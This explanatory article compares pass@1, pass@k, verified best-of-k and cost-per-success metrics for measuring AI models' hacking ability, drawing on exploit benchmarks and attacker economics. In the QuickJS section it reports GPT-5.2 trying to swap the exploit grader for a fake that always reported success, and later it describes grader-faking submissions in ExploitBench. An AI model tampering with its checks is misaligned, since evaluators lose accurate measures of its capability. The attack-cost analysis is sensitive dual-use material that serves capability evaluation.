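# Which attempt-count metric reflects an attacker's real chances: pass@1, pass@k or verified best-of-k

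## What do pass@1, pass@k and verified best-of-k measure?

AI developers and independent testers measure a language model's hacking skill by setting it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a copy of a website. The same model often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next, so testers run each task several times and summarize the results in one number. Pass@1 is how often a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. Verified best-of-k is how often an attacker ends up with a working result after making k attempts and picking one using whatever checks are available. The same sixteen runs can give 6% on one of these metrics and 75% on another. Which metric comes closest to an attacker's real chances depends on the attacker's circumstances and on what the tester counted as an attempt and as a success.

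### Vulnerabilities, crashes and exploits

CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy (*Vulnerability*). The cause may be a defect in the code, a poor configuration or an unexpected interaction between two systems.

Many of the vulnerabilities in AI hacking tests are memory errors in C or C++ programs, where the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Such an error can have no visible effect, so testers build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks every memory access and crashes the program when one is invalid. An input that reliably triggers the crash is called a proof of concept, because it shows that the flaw is real.

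An exploit usually means more than a proof of concept, but CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines the term broadly enough to include one. It counts any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if the effect only demonstrates that the vulnerability exists. People who build tests tend to make finer distinctions. The guide *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* separates four levels: finding the vulnerability, reproducing it with a proof of concept, running unauthorised code on the target, and reaching an attacker's goal such as stealing data. To check for unauthorised code, testers often hide a secret string, called a flag, where only a working exploit can reach it. These tests are called "capture the flag". A success rate means little unless the reader knows which level it refers to, because a model that triggers a crash in most attempts may never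 get its own code to run.

### What one attempt is, and why attempts differ

In these tests the model works as an agent. Software called a harness or scaffold lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step, so the score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. An attempt (also called a run, rollout, trial or sample) is one complete, independent run of that agent on a task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a programming agent up to 250 times on each task and counted a whole back-and-forth between model and tools as one attempt. Within a single attempt an agent may try something, see it fail and try something else dozens of times, so a pass@1 score is very different from the success rate of a single guess.

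Attempts at an identical task differ because a language model samples each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. A different draw early on may lead the agent to open a different file, which changes the steps that follow. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, kept the task and the database fixed between attempts. Outcomes still differed, and the only source of variation was the sampled words of the agent and of a simulated customer.

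Testers can make a model's attempts more or less varied with a setting called temperature, and the best setting depends on the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that, for one model, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. More varied attempts include more bad ones, but pass@k requires only one success. A tester who tunes an agent for single attempts may therefore understate what it can do in a hundred attempts.

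### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

If a tester runs a task n times and c of the attempts succeed, the estimate of pass@1 is c/n.

The usual estimate of pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen and colleagues were introducing Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, and tested it on 164 programming problems, each with unit tests, which are small checks that a program returns the right outputs. Earlier researchers had generated k answers per problem and called the problem solved if any of them passed. That is a correct reading of pass@k, but the result can swing a good deal from one batch of k answers to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 answers per problem, counted the correct ones, and for values of k up to 100 calculated

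pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n recorded attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices in which every attempt failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that k recorded attempts picked at random all failed. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n.

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task and succeeds once. Its pass@1 is 1/16, or about 6%. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts from the 16, and 455 of them leave out the single success, so pass@12 is 1 − 455/1820, or 75%. If the agent succeeds twice, only 91 of the 1,820 choices leave out both successes, and pass@12 rises to 95%.

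The numbers 16 and 12 come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety document for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reported pass@12 from 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag task and described the score as taken "over the best set of rollouts". Taken literally, that description is hard to reconcile with the formula above, because the best 12 of 16 attempts include a success whenever there is one.

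Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation, which treats the measured 1/16 as the true success rate and computes 1 − (1 − 1/16)^12 = 54%, is biased and gives results that are too low on average. The 75% from the combinatorial formula is also imprecise. If an agent's true success rate were 1/16, its true pass@12 would be 54%, but in about 36% of such tests it would fail all 16 attempts and score a pass@12 of zero. In another 38% it would succeed exactly once and score 75%. The formula is right on average over many repetitions, but its estimate for one task with 16 attempts can be far off. Averaging over a large set of tasks makes the result much steadier.

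Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before it is averaged across problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small language model that succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard for the model, it would solve 96% of them with ten attempts at each. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems, however often it tries. A benchmark's average pass@1 is therefore not enough to work out its pass@k, and a model with a low average may still do a few tasks easily while being unable to do many others.

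Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that people should rarely use pass@k. He points out that a twenty-sided die that "succeeds" on 5% of throws has a pass@100 of 99.4%, and that some value of k will make almost anything look good. His complaint is about products, because a customer whose agent works once in ten tries will be unhappy. He allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop, where paying for more attempts greatly raises the chance of success. Some attacks plausibly fit that exception, so his objection does not settle whether pass@k is useful in security.

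### Picking the attempt that worked: verified best-of-k

A pass@12 of 75% helps an attacker only if the attacker can tell which of the 12 results works. In a test this is easy, because the evaluator has the answers. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k answers, picked by an "oracle" that already knows the unit tests. In their experiments, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single answer, and 77.5% with 100 answers per problem and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 attempts depended on having the unit tests.

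Brown and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing coverage, the share of tasks for which some attempt is right, from precision, the ability to identify the right attempt. Extra attempts raise only coverage. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which more samples make a useful result more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. Recognising it requires a separate signal, such as the result of running the code.

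Verified best-of-k counts both parts. It is the probability that the result which the attacker's own verifier selects from k attempts really works, where a verifier is any check that accepts or rejects a result: a crash detector, a test suite, a person. Iyengar gives an exact expression for a simple case. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let the verifier accept a good result with probability t and a bad one with probability f. An attempt is then both good and acceptable to the verifier with probability a = tp, and acceptable at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the attacker takes one of the accepted results at random, and comes away with nothing when the verifier accepts none, then

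verified best-of-k = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The right-hand factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. The fraction a/s is the chance that an accepted result is real.

Two extreme verifiers show how the metrics relate. One that makes no errors has t = 1 and f = 0, so a and s both equal p, and the expression becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k for an agent whose true success rate is p. One that accepts everything has t = f = 1, and the expression becomes p, or pass@1, because the attacker makes k attempts and then picks one blindly. With enough attempts, an imperfect verifier gives a value between pass@1 and pass@k if it accepts good results more readily than bad ones. If it favors bad results, the attacker does worse than with a blind pick.

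Research on software-engineering agents already reports these quantities side by side, usually as Best@k, the success rate when a verifier chooses among k attempts, and Oracle Pass@k, the rate when the choice is perfect. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models made 16 attempts at each programming task. A perfect choice among the 16 would have solved 51.4% of the tasks for one model and 65.6% for the other, while a random choice solved 22.6% and 39.6%. The difference is the most a verifier could add over random choice. In an older study, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), a trained verifier achieved part of the possible gain, raising Best@k from 20.6% at one attempt to 32.0% at 16.

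### When every attempt has to succeed

None of these metrics measures reliability. For that, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all of k attempts succeed, with the estimate C(c, k) / C(n, k). The notation is unfortunately close to pass@k, and the two move in opposite directions as k grows. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts, to take Anthropic's example, has a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three. With 16 attempts on record and k = 12, the contrast looks like this:

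| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 | All 12 succeed (pass^12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 14 | 88% | 100% | 5% |
| 15 | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass@12 and pass^12 give opposite verdicts, and neither hints at the 50%.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) reports two runs of OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, using GPT-5 on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 web-hacking challenges with hidden flags. The agent solved 70 challenges in each run, 81 in at least one run and 59 in both. The same 208 attempts thus support a score of 67%, 78% or 57%, and more attempts per challenge would widen the gap.

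### Three facts about the attacker

The conditions of that experiment made retrying easy. An attempt cost about 27 cents on average, and a failed one had no consequences because the target was a container that the testers had started themselves. Checking an attempt cost almost nothing and left little room for error, because the testers planted a fresh random flag each time and the agent either produced it or did not. Under such conditions, pass@k fairly describes what the agent can achieve.

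A real attacker may be worse off on any of these points. The cost of each attempt limits k and so affects whether the expected cost per success (the total cost divided by the number of successes) is low enough to make the attack worthwhile. The cost and accuracy of checking determine how far verified best-of-k falls below pass@k. If one visible mistake alerts the defender and rules out a second attempt, pass@1 is the relevant metric. If an operation needs many successes in a row, pass^k is a closer measure.

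OpenAI used both pass@k and pass@1 in a single document. For simulated network intrusions, it recorded a pass if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. For CVE-Bench, a set of real web-application vulnerabilities that the agent had to probe remotely without seeing the source code, it reported pass@1 over three attempts. OpenAI said it did so because consistency affects both the cost of an attack and whether the attacker can evade defences that monitor for attempts at scale.

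## When does the ability to retry make a low success rate dangerous?

An agent that solves a task in only 1% of its attempts can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry cheaply. If each attempt costs a dollar and failing has no other cost, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to pay about $100 for a success. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, uses this example in *When Success Rates Mislead* to argue that evaluators should report the expected cost per success next to the success rate.

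### What a success costs

Suppose an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p. The attacker pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, must start again, so the expected number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N. This gives N = 1/p and an expected cost per success of a/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) uses the same formula for language models in general. The formula requires attempts to be independent and equally likely to succeed, and it gives an infinite cost when p is zero.

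Irregular gives two examples, both from a model it describes only as state of the art. In a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In the other challenge, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Irregular thinks evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved.

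About $958 of the $965 pays for failed runs. A successful run of the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing agent may continue to the limit of 1,000 steps.

The same gap appears on a larger scale in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). They ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. An attacker who needed a flaw that serious should therefore budget for about $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker who could use any of them would have paid hundreds of dollars for each.

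Cost per success is also only as precise as the success rate used to calculate it. Irregular does not say how many runs it made. One success in 24 runs, for example, would give a rate of about 4.2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the expected cost per success would then be between about $190 and $38,000.

### When an attack pays

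Let V be what a success is worth to the attacker, and F the other costs of getting it, such as building the agent, paying people to direct it and sorting real results from false ones. The attack pays on average if

V > a/p + F

or, put another way, if p is greater than a/(V − F). When attempts are cheap and the prize is large, the success rate needed can be tiny.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* tested whether three leading models of 2025 could retrieve a hidden flag from each of ten practice websites, each modelled on a real security failure. All three models solved the same nine, at an expected cost per success below $10 in every case. For seven of those nine, the paper also lists a bounty, the reward that a company pays to an outsider who reports a flaw, ranging from $2,000 to $27,500. On three of the harder sites, the models succeeded in 30%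 to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. The smallest bounty for those three was $5,000. If a bounty is a fair guide to the value of an attack, and F is small, an attacker would have broken even at a success rate of 0.04%.

Those conditions may well not hold. A bounty is only a rough estimate of what a criminal could earn, and Wiz Research and Irregular say their figures leave out the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any human involved. The agents also knew there was something to find. When the testers gave them a whole domain to search instead of a single site, the agents found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

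Searching the real internet could raise the cost far more, because most sites will not have the flaw. Suppose one site in a thousand has it, each attempt costs $2, and the agent succeeds on 45% of the flawed sites. The overall success rate is then 0.045%, and a success costs about $4,400 before any other expense. That is less than some of the bounties, but no longer negligible.

Even a profitable attack may not be a new danger, because the attacker might already have had a cheaper way to do it. Erol and colleagues allow for this in their general framework by comparing the cost of the cheapest model with the cost of hiring a human expert. A $965 intrusion matters a lot if the alternative is a $20,000 specialist's fee, but less if a working exploit is on sale for $500.

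Irregular intends its metric for groups with limited resources that can attack many systems at once and do not need to breach any particular one. These groups can try the same system repeatedly because a failed attempt often leaves it unchanged, and they risk little by failing because it is hard to prove who was responsible. Defenders have to pick out the real threats from many failed attempts and harmless traffic.

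Irregular argues for these conditions but doesn't measure how often they hold. They are easiest to accept for offline search, like the OpenBSD work, where the agents ran in a container cut off from other systems and a failure wasted only money and time. I am more hesitant to call the network challenge practically solved, because a 4.16% success rate means about 23 failed intrusions for each success, and a defender may notice those failures on a live target.

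### The odds behind the average

At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who budgets $224, the average cost of a success, can afford 58 attempts and has a 37% chance that all of them fail. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate per attempt. An even chance of at least one success therefore takes 41 attempts, or about $156, and a 95% chance takes 175 attempts, or about $667. A group that runs hundreds of such attacks will pay close to the average for each success, but an attacker with one target and a fixed budget may not.

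These sums also assume that the attacker knows p. In practice, a run of failures might be bad luck, or it might mean that the agent cannot do the task at all. Suppose an attacker initially thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeds 1.7% of the time or that it never will. The first attempt, which costs $3.81, is worth making if a success is worth more than about $450. After 175 failures, the chance that the agent can do the task has dropped to about 5%, and another attempt is worth making only if a success is worth more than about $4,700.

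Models of attack economics accounted for this before language models existed. In an example from *Cybersecurity Strategies The QuERIES Methodology*, an attacker tries to defeat a protection scheme by trial and error, and the best policy is to give up after about 151 hours without success. An attacker who follows that policy succeeds only about a quarter of the time.

### Tasks that no attempt solved

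If every attempt fails, the measured success rate is zero and the cost per success can't be calculated, but the true rate may be above zero. The highest success rate p that would still produce n straight failures at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and is close to 3/n once n reaches 20 or so. A hundred straight failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

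OpenAI used 16 attempts per task in its capture-the-flag tests. If a model fails all 16, its true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 17% (the exact 95% upper confidence limit), which corresponds to a pass@12 of 89%.

The bound can also be expressed in dollars. If n attempts costing $a each all fail, the lowest expected cost per success compatible with the result is about a ÷ (3/n), or a third of the total spent. Irregular contrasts a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 with one that the testers abandoned after $2. If each sum covered 20 or more attempts, the first result would rule out an expected cost below about $3,300, while the second would rule out only costs below about 67 cents. A report that a model "never solved" a task therefore means very little unless it also gives the amount spent.

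The length of each attempt matters too, because the bound applies only to attempts like the tester's. In an experiment with Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use up to 50 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Any number of shorter attempts might have failed to solve those tasks. AISI later found that the latest models scored even higher with 100 million tokens or more.

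### Longer attempts or more of them

An attacker with a fixed budget can buy many short attempts or a few long ones. If failed attempts run to their limit, doubling the limit roughly doubles their cost, so the cost per success falls only if the success rate also about doubles. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points, which can double a success rate near zero but is a small relative gain when the rate is already high. On the difficult tasks that AISI and Irregular examined, the cost per success therefore fell at first as the limit rose, then began to climb.

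In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds in 5% of attempts with a limit of 2 million tokens and in 30% with a limit of 50 million. The short attempts use at most 40 million tokens per success. The failed long attempts alone use about 117 million per success if they run to the limit. The long attempts therefore need around three times as many tokens per success, which would suit an attacker who can make only a few attempts but not one who can retry freely.

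Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found a milder version of this on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. They ran each model three times per challenge, with a limit of $2.10 an attempt, and then recalculated the results as if they had stopped each attempt at 80 cents. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive model with openly available weights, the higher limit raised the number of successes from 89 to 101 out of 117. Dividing the total cost by those counts gives 34 cents per success at the lower limit and 48 cents at the higher one, and the extra 12 successes cost about $1.54 each. (The paper's own dollar figures are three times as high, because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one.)

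The cheapest successes in that comparison came from one of the least successful models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 attempts and solved the challenge in the other 11, at about 14 cents per success. Refusals cost almost nothing, so they barely raised the average cost per success. Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI had verified their account, and Sol's success rate was 87%, although other conditions may also have changed.

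Pooling tasks also distorts the cost per success, even without refusals. If each attempt costs $1 and an agent solves one task half the time and another 1% of the time, the first costs $2 per success and the second $100. With equal numbers of attempts at each, dividing total cost by total successes gives about $3.90. As with pass@k, the calculation has to start from individual tasks.

### How quickly a dollar figure dates

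Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Prices for other kinds of AI work have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, Irregular's $224 would fall to about $17 after one year and little more than a dollar after two.

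The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest when models had only just reached it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and two years later the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. If hacking follows the same pattern, cost estimates will go out of date fastest for tasks that models have only begun to solve. But the five benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games, so the exact rates are not a reliable guide to hacking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the general decline lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year, and a 5-fold fall would cut the cost of the $224 challenge to $45.

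Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. This is compatible with the falling prices Roodman and Bye found, since they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score. An attacker who wants to repeat a known kind of attack can also choose the cheapest model that works, and will probably benefit from the fall, but one who always uses the newest reasoning model may not pay less.

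Irregular suggests that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts alongside dollar costs. Token counts let readers apply current prices, but they also go out of date. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied up to 12 models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and found that newer models solved capture-the-flag tasks more reliably and with fewer output tokens. Costs also differ between attackers at any one time. Irregular notes that a skilled group may have better tools than the evaluator and pay less per attempt, while a novice who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more.

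### Choosing k from a budget

Pass@k doesn't account for the cost of attempts. Expected cost per success does, but it doesn't show how many attempts a success takes. An expected cost of $224 could mean 59 attempts at $3.81 each or a single $224 attempt that always works, and those are very different threats if anyone is watching the target.

A reader who knows both a and p can calculate either metric, and can also work out the chance of success for a given budget B, which is pass@k with k set to B/a, rounded down. For Irregular's two challenges, assuming independent attempts and taking the measured rates as exact, the results are:

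| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an attempt | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| pass@1 | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| pass@12 | 19% | 40% |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Chance of success with $100 | 36% (26 attempts) | 8% (2 attempts) |
| Chance of success with $1,000 | 99% (262 attempts) | 64% (24 attempts) |

At k = 12, the network challenge looks easier than the cryptography challenge, but 12 attempts at it cost about $482, compared with $46 for the cryptography challenge. With equal budgets, the cryptography challenge looks easier. Using the same k for both arbitrarily gives the attacker about ten times the budget for the network challenge.

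Any single budget is also somewhat arbitrary, since a lone criminal and a government can spend very different amounts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a wide range of computing budgets. The low end shows what attackers with few resources could do, and the high end shows what well-funded ones could do. Even a wide range may not go high enough, since all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

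## When does a crash or proof of concept verify itself?

The expected cost per success assumes the attacker knows which attempts succeeded. For some attacks, finding this out costs almost nothing. If an agent produces an input that should crash a program, the attacker can run the program on it and see whether it crashes. For other attacks, a person has to read the agent's report and decide whether it is true, which can easily cost more than the attempt did.

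Heelan (2026) argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an attacker can trade money for results only with a verifier that is accurate, fast and free of human work. Speed and automation matter because agents produce many more candidates than successes. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write proofs of concept for known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29 of 104 tasks on Mozilla's SpiderMonkey engine using 7,914 validation runs, or about 273 per solved task. A person who spent five minutes checking each run would need almost 23 hours per solved task.

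How often a verifier accepts bad results or rejects good ones depends mostly on what it observes.

### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

In January 2026 Heelan published an experiment with close to ideal conditions for checking exploits. The target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter with about 74,000 lines of C code. One of Heelan's agents had found a previously unreported memory error in it. He gave a description of the flaw and a proof of concept to agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked them for working exploits. Across scenarios, he varied which defences were switched on and what the exploit had to do, such as open a command shell, write a file or connect back to the attacker's server.

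Heelan generally ran ten attempts per model in each scenario, with a limit of 30 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios and solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 all but two, but Heelan's technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, shows that he never ran Opus 4.5 on one of those two, the hardest scenario. *Anamnesis* also lists seven configurations, one more than the post counts. He warns that ten attempts are too few to say for certain which model is better.

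In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write a given text to a file while a full set of modern defences was active. Heelan ran only GPT-5.2 on it and raised the limit to 60 million tokens. One attempt succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50. He was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. Here and in two other scenarios, he stopped as soon as one agent succeeded. The $150 estimate is therefore based on a single success, and a second one might cost much more or much less.

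To check an exploit meant to open a shell, Heelan's verifier listened for a network connection, ran the QuickJS interpreter with the exploit, and sent a command that would make the connection if a shell received it. QuickJS can't normally open network connections or start other programs, so a connection meant that the exploit had worked. The agents could run this check while they worked, and Heelan could rerun it on their submissions. He considers the verifier possibly the most important part of the agent. Without one, he writes in *Anamnesis*, a model facing a hard task returns "all sorts of false positives and other nonsense".

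In one scenario, the exploit was not allowed to contain fixed memory offsets, so that it would also work on other builds of the program. This requirement was harder to check because a single run doesn't show whether an exploit meets it, so Heelan's verifier asked Opus 4.5 to read the code and judge. In one attempt, GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that delivered this judgement with a fake that always reported success. Running the exploit on several differently compiled copies of QuickJS would probably have been a better test, because it relies on what the exploit does and not on an opinion about its code.

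Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex, so his experiment could not show that the same models would succeed against a browser. He also notes that the exploits relied on gaps in defences that human exploit writers already use, and did not defeat any defence in a new and general way, although the full combinations of gaps were new.

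The caveat about browsers no longer applies to more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working exploit from them. Human experts supervised the test for safety but gave the model no ideas.

### What the main verifiers observe

A sanitizer detects invalid memory accesses. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used sanitizers to grade agents on 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The check is automatic, and when a sanitizer reports an invalid access, one almost certainly occurred.

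That finding is limited, however, because a proof of concept shows that an attacker can reach or reproduce a bug, but not that the bug can do any harm (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). A sanitizer also stops the program at the first invalid access, so Wang, Schiller and colleagues had to rebuild the target programs in *ExploitGym* without sanitizers before an agent could exploit them.

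Sanitizers also miss some serious flaws. Browser engines contain a just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, found that flaws in these compilers rarely cause a crash, because the compiler produces the wrong machine code, which does not necessarily make an invalid memory access. *When Flaws Cascade* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines, traces how logic errors pass through several stages before they corrupt memory. An input that triggers only the early stages can look harmless.

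An attacker who discards every input that doesn't crash the normal build of a program can miss an exploitable bug, as one ExploitGym task shows. The supplied proof of concept failed an internal consistency check in a debugging build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, but caused only an ordinary error message in the normal build. GPT-5.4 developed it into an exploit that ran its own code, in 71 minutes and for $15.80. Several of the browser's defences were off, and the model could not do the same with them on.

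A crash alone doesn't show which flaw caused it. If the developers have already fixed the flaw, testers can run the crashing input on the program before and after the patch. CyberGym counts an attempt as a success if the sanitizer reports an error before the patch and none afterwards. An attacker looking for unknown flaws can't use this test, because no patch exists yet.

Lee and colleagues measured how often such rules go wrong on SEC-bench Pro. Counting every crash as a success was too generous. GPT-5.5 caused a crash in 58 of the 103 V8 tasks but succeeded on the intended flaw in only 49 of those, and Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 42 but succeeded in only 23. Requiring a crash before the patch and a clean exit after it was much too strict, and discarded 204 of 464 valid successes. Sometimes the patched program ended with a harmless error code or the test environment failed. In other cases,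 the patched program still crashed because the patch left a closely related problem in place.

Lee and colleagues therefore run each input on a third build, the latest version of the program, and have a language model weigh the evidence from all three. Their judge accepted 455 results, four of them wrongly, and missed 13 valid ones. But when OpenAI used the May 2026 version of the benchmark, it found that the public grader could not trace crashes to their root causes accurately enough. It added an agent that studies the record of each attempt and tests whether repairing the relevant source files stops the proof of concept from working.

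These two assessments are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's version of the benchmark contained only browser-engine tasks, and Lee and colleagues report that their judge made no errors on those tasks. The grader may have changed between versions, or the two groups may disagree about what counts as the root cause. Lee and colleagues also set the correct answers themselves, by manual review, so their error rates were not measured independently.

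A secret flag gives much stronger evidence than a crash. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a proof of concept and must turn it into an exploit that gains forbidden privileges and reads a freshly generated flag. An agent that submits the right flag has broken through a security boundary and could not have remembered or guessed the flag.

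ExploitGym can confirm a flag automatically, but a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a judge, an agent that reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. They compared two such judges with human experts on 58 successful attempts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. On a larger set of 313 attempts, the two judges disagreed about 19, and human reviewers had to decide those cases.

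Testers can adapt flags to many settings. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark built on real devices and software, the evaluators install an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone. If the name appears in the reasoning of an agent that has only browser access, the agent has very likely bypassed a restriction, even if it never completes the attack. An attacker can plant flags the same way on a private copy of the target.

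Heelan's network connection is an example of another kind of check, which tests whether the program did something it could not normally do. ExploitBench uses this kind of check for its highest level. The exploit must make V8's main thread, which runs a page's JavaScript, change its own name to a random string, and JavaScript has no command for that. Lee and Brumley preferred this to a flag because an agent might reach a flag through a debugging feature that no real browser offers. However, the check works only for V8 and rejects some genuine exploits that finish in a different way.

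Even so, they had to guard against fakes. They disabled commands that would have let a script read the grader's secrets from disk, and one that would have let it imitate a crash. They also ran each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gave credit only if it worked every time. The agent had hardcoded a memory address in 429 submissions, none of which received credit.

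### From a crash to the attacker's own code

ExploitBench divides the path from reaching a flaw to exploiting it into 16 steps. Lee and Brumley call them flags, although they are demonstrated abilities, not secret strings. The flags fall into five tiers, from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The tiers refer to V8's sandbox, a barrier around the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects.

| Tier | Flags | What the agent has shown | How the grader checks it |
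|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | The input runs the flawed function and the flawed lines | Records which lines of code ran |
| 4 | 3 | The flaw has a visible effect, such as a sanitizer error or a crash | Compares the vulnerable and patched builds |
| 3 | 4 | The agent can locate and forge objects, and read and write memory inside the sandbox | Uses random test objects and values that change in every round |
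| 2 | 5 | The agent can find where parts of the program lie in memory, and read and write outside the sandbox | Uses fresh random values and checks the reported locations |
| 1 | 2 | The agent can redirect the program and run its own code | Looks for a jump to a random address, then for the random thread name |

A benchmark that stops at crashes covers only the two lowest ExploitBench tiers, which have become easy for the best models. CyberGym's best score was about 20% in the original paper and had reached 85.6% by June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses the same tiers, separately reports the share of attempts that reach tier 2 or higher, because several models had got stuck there.

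How useful a crash is to an attacker depends on which model the attacker has. With three attempts at each of 41 known V8 flaws, GPT-5.5 reached tier 4 on 27 of them and ran its own code on none in the standard setup. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached tier 4 on 37 and ran its own code on 18. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a full score, though OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of these old flaws. Crashes that were nearly useless to an attacker with GPT-5.5 might have led to many working exploits for one with a stronger model.

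Some crashes don't help an attacker, whichever model is used. According to Irregular, a real bug may be useless in practice because the flawed code doesn't run in the deployed configuration, the attacker's input never reaches it, or the bug doesn't combine with anything else into a useful attack. A crash that requires full control of the machine also gives an intruder very little that they didn't already have, so SEC-bench Pro counts 98 of the 137 Linux flaws as solved only if the proof of concept works from an ordinary user account.

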